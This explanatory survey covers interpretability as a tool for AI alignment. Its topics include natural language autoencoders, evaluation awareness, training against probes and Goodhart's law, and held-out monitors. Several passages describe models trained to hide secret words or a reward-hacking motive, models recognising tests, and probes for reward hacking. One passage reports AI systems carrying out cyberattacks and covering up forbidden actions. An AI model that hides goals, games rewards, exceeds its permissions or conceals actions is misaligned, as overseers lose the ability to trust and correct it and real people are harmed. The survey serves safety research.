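An explanation can be false even if its words have their normal meanings. The verbaliser might, for instance, just restate the input or guess from it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All three versions of a model read the same text, but the explanations differed and named the secret word at 14–27% of positions, which restating the text can't explain. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise recovered most such words by verbalising the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's.

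But explanations contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat throughout training. On average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. False claims on a related subject helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims.

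Denamganaï measured the same weakness more directly by using the reconstructor to rank explanations of an activation. It ranked the right explanation above those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that difference could be luck. The training objective makes such a result likely, because it only requires an explanation to lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation and never compares a true explanation with a slightly false one.

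Longer training does not reliably improve explanations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested explanations of the small model Qwen3-8B on several auditing tasks. All the scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing the period of a book and the method behind a maths answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training replaced this information with details more useful for reconstructing the activation.

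They also tried rewarding accuracy directly, with a judge that checked claims against the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. Using it only for the last 50 steps made claims much more accurate and did little other harm, though the explanations became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected. But the judge could check only claims about the text, and auditors mostly care about what the model is doing with it.

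Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't verify claims of that kind. Suppose an explanation says that an activation responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation, so the second part could be false without making the reconstruction worse. This may not always happen, since the mouse experiment shows that a claim about a plan can affect the reconstruction. But Šekrst and Geld reply that training rewards such a claim for its effect on the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim is true.

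Their objection matters most for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic generally made the signs rarer. This shows that the explanations track something about the tests, which could be a belief that someone is testing the model or, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a representation of how artificial the prompt looks.

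Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they test in other ways. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

They also tested the method on a model that others had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system and hide this. AI agents using an NLA could discover the model's underlying motive without access to its training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The researchers already knew the motive because it had been planted, which would not be true of a hidden motive that arose by accident.

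## Interpretability training as an alignment strategy

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that a model is aligned, because a model with a hidden goal may behave well until its situation changes. Interpretability could help by showing why a model behaves as it does. Some researchers therefore want to make it part of training, instead of only inspecting finished models.

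### Readable models and intentional design

The more modest version of this strategy is to build models that are easier to study, such as Steerling-8B and the weight-sparse transformers. The blog essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* argues that unwanted goals develop during training, so analysis of only the finished model starts after they have formed. The essay also infers from the impossibility theorem for disentangling autoencoders that designers must deliberately build in readable structure. But the theorem requires only some inductive bias, and the β-VAE's helpful bias arose by accident.

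Networks may often become interpretable without being trained for it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits Inception v1, a vision model in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that most neurons in large language models are understandable too, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, training specifically for interpretability may be largely unnecessary.

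A more ambitious version uses interpretability tools to control what a model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) calls this *intentional design* and illustrates it with a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would teach a model both maths and pirate speech. To find out what a text would teach, Goodfire takes the gradient g, which shows how changes in the activations would affect the loss, and compares it with each latent of a sparse autoencoder:

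attribution of latent i = average over tokens of zᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here zᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ is its dictionary vector. The pirate text strongly affected latents for maths and pirate speech, but also latents for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which a developer probably didn't mean to teach. With a list like this, the developer could keep the maths and reject the rest. A language model given written principles might eventually make this choice for every training example.

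Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms work but says they can so far shape only fairly simple behaviours.

### Why a training target may stop being a check

Critics object that an interpretability tool is no longer a trustworthy check once training rewards its output. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Mowshowitz says to train only on what a model produces, never on an analysis of how the model produced it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly hopes to use interpretability as a test set, a check that plays no part in training.

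Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training rewards some proxy for good behaviour. Whether a model's internals make a worse proxy than its outputs is then an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the method. Many methods use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations:

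| Use of the probe | What training can change to improve the score |
|---|---|
| In the loss, with gradients through the probe | The activations, with exact information about which changes help |
| As a reward, without those gradients | The activations or the text, but only by trial and error |
| As a reward, on a frozen copy that reads the model's text | Only the text |

Any of these can also involve retraining the probe regularly. Nanda considers this especially risky because repeated retraining could make the model hard to probe at all, whereas researchers could probably train a new probe if the model had been trained with a fixed one.

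Nanda also expects fewer problems when the model has an acceptable alternative to the unwanted solution. If the only way to do well on a task is to get around an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If another solution does almost as well, the intervention only has to make the unwanted one slightly less attractive.

A commenter on Nanda's post objects that this ignores the order of the checks. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the internals, but those who train on the internals have no deeper level left to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, so one may still work when another fails. The commenter also fears that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it is harmful.

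Nanda is less worried about rewards that provide no gradients through the probe than about rewards that do, but another commenter suspects that those without gradients are worse, because whatever the model learns from them may carry over to other probes.

Steven Byrnes, whose essay quotes Mowshowitz, thinks the objection is right about language models but sees a possible exception. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a reward can depend on beliefs, such as the belief that a distant friend is suffering, but it directly updates only desires. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the beliefs that the reward depends on. Language models have no such separation, though a commenter suggests restricting which weights a training signal can update. Byrnes concedes that indirect pressure could still cause problems.

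Goodfire has some experimental evidence that the risk is manageable. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, using a probe for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a reward and running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that hallucinations became rarer, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model's own activations.

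These results are encouraging, especially the last, but using a frozen copy avoids the hardest case. The copy receives only the text the trained model writes, so the trained model can't improve its reward by changing its activations unless the text changes too. Hallucinations are also easier to study than motives, because people can check factual statements against other sources.

### Goodhart's law

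Goodhart's law is often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that this depends on the kind of errors the measure makes. They write

M = G + ξ

where M is the score, G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G among the cases with the highest M.

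Suppose half of a model's units are readable (G = 1) and half are not (G = 0), and errors are independent of readability. Someone keeps only the units that score above a threshold m. A readable unit needs an error above m − 1 to pass, while an unreadable one needs an error above m. The odds that a unit that passes is readable are therefore

P(ξ > m − 1) / P(ξ > m)

This table shows the resulting share of readable units for three error distributions: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

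| Errors | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (light tail) | 87% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Exponential | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law (heavy tail) | 89% | 70% | 58% |

With normal errors, an error above 9 is thousands of times more common than one above 10, so the readable units' head start of 1 matters more and more as the threshold rises. With power-law errors, an error above 9 is only 1.37 times as common as one above 10, so the head start hardly matters, and the share of readable units falls back towards the original 50%. The score looks best under mild selection when errors follow a power law, which is also when hard selection fails.

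El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for goals that vary continuously. If the goal and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every increase in the score reflects a real improvement in the goal, however strong the selection. The correlation between score and goal within the top group still drops towards zero, partly because the scores in that group are so similar. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case *benign*. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, stronger selection first improves the goal, then returns it to the average it would have without selection. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, strong selection works very well.

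A high correlation between score and goal may not make it safe to select only the highest scores. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least about the top √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide. In one of their examples, where the goal was also heavy-tailed, the rule set the limit at about the top 1 in 256, but the correlation turned negative only around the top 1 in 4 million.

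Errors may also depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. The expected goal then falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where m is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. Lighter tails make the expected goal fall faster in this case, so the tail of the errors alone doesn't determine the result. Interpretability scores could well have this kind of dependence. For example, a unit that responds to a few nearly identical pictures can have a high MonoScore because it misses most of its category.

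These results describe selection from a fixed population of units. Training also creates new units, so it can produce errors that were rare or absent in the population researchers first tested the score on. The models also don't include an adversary.

### What to measure

Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that people usually observe neither the goal nor the error. To estimate them for an interpretability score, researchers would need to apply an independent check, such as known factors, blinded human judgements or interventions, to models trained with increasing weight on the score. They would then need to test whether the units with the largest errors are also the least readable.

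The highest-scoring units need extra attention. If one unit in 1,000 has a very large error, a random sample of 200 units will contain no such units about 82% of the time. Yet training may make these units more common.

Many interpretability scores, such as a judge's accuracy, can't exceed 1, so their errors can't have heavy tails. The practical concern is that readability may stop improving as the score approaches its maximum, as sometimes happened in Bazzani and Mossing's tests of natural language autoencoders.

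### What identifiability implies for oversight

Independence alone can't identify hidden factors, and next-token prediction leaves a language model's axes undetermined. It may therefore be impossible to get a complete and unique list of a model's features without further assumptions. If so, nobody could certify a model as safe by checking such a list and finding nothing bad.

But oversight may need only a few named variables, and the choice of axes matters much less for those. In the earlier example, adding the second coordinate to the first changed the representation from (1, 2) to (3, 2). A detector that read the first coordinate before the change can now subtract the second from the first and still get 1. A classifier learns the right combination from labelled examples.

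Getting the labels is the harder problem. Guide Labs labelled text for tens of thousands of concepts, most of them topics. A deception label in such a set would mark text about deception, not attempts by the model to deceive someone. Labels for intentions are scarce because nobody can observe an intention directly.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect something closer to an intention. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended, and the probes detect a clear internal signal that Goodfire found accompanies it. Cheating often leaves evidence in an AI agent's actions that people can use to label examples, but an aim the model has not yet acted on leaves no such evidence.

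Identifiability theorems also don't cover models that have reasons to mislead. They concern what can be inferred from data about the process that generated them. The position of a shape in a picture doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it, but a capable model's activations might change if the model can recognise a test. The theorem about language models assumes that two models make the same predictions in every context, and tests cover only some contexts. A model that behaves differently in untested contexts might still be interpretable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

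### The call to state assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the conditions under which their evidence would single out one explanation. For example, if changing an autoencoder latent changes a model's output, the latent matters causally. But calling it one of the model's basic units also assumes that the autoencoder found the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption, in which about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

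Under their proposal, a paper's abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, give a test or possible counterevidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers. None had a section on the assumptions needed to support causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness or monosemanticity to support a causal claim without stating these assumptions, and three more did so in part. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such sections. By their coding, 19 to 26 of the papers used scores in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

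The second audit is weak evidence about missing sections because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, not the main text where a section would appear. The first audit searched the main texts, but one person coded all ten papers, and Lin and Liu had chosen those papers deliberately. Neither audit shows how common the problem is, though the proposal would be reasonable even if the problem were rare. Papers on models trained to be interpretable should also state which of the reported scores training rewarded.

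### Current priorities at the laboratories

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also carried out cyberattacks on real people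 and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour.

Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

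### Keeping some measures out of training

Goodfire proposes training models with one set of interpretability tools and testing them with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly. Tests before release can be slower and more thorough. For example, they can use AI agents that investigate the model, or language models trained to answer questions about its activations.

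This works only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent features, so training that undermines one tool could undermine others.

Repeated use can also weaken a held-out test, even if its result is never part of a training loss. Suppose a test wrongly passes a flawed model 10% of the time, and a developer keeps training new models until one passes. If every model is flawed and the errors are independent, the chance that one passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Developers therefore need to limit how often they use the test, or keep another test in reserve.

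There is little evidence yet on whether an interpretability tool held out of training stays reliable after training on a different one. Goodfire calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical for now. Nanda doesn't know whether training against a probe would make other kinds of tools less reliable. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as a test set, because Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

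Held-out tools have at least been useful in ordinary audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and supported their findings with independent methods. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the model under study, so the autoencoder can provide a separate check.

Researchers could test this more directly by planting a known flaw. In an Anthropic exercise, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing the objective. Researchers could repeat this with models that were also trained on one interpretability tool, at several strengths, and let the investigators use only other tools. If the investigators found the flaw as often as in a model without the extra training, that would be good evidence for splitting tools between training and investigation, at least for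 flaws that resemble the planted one.
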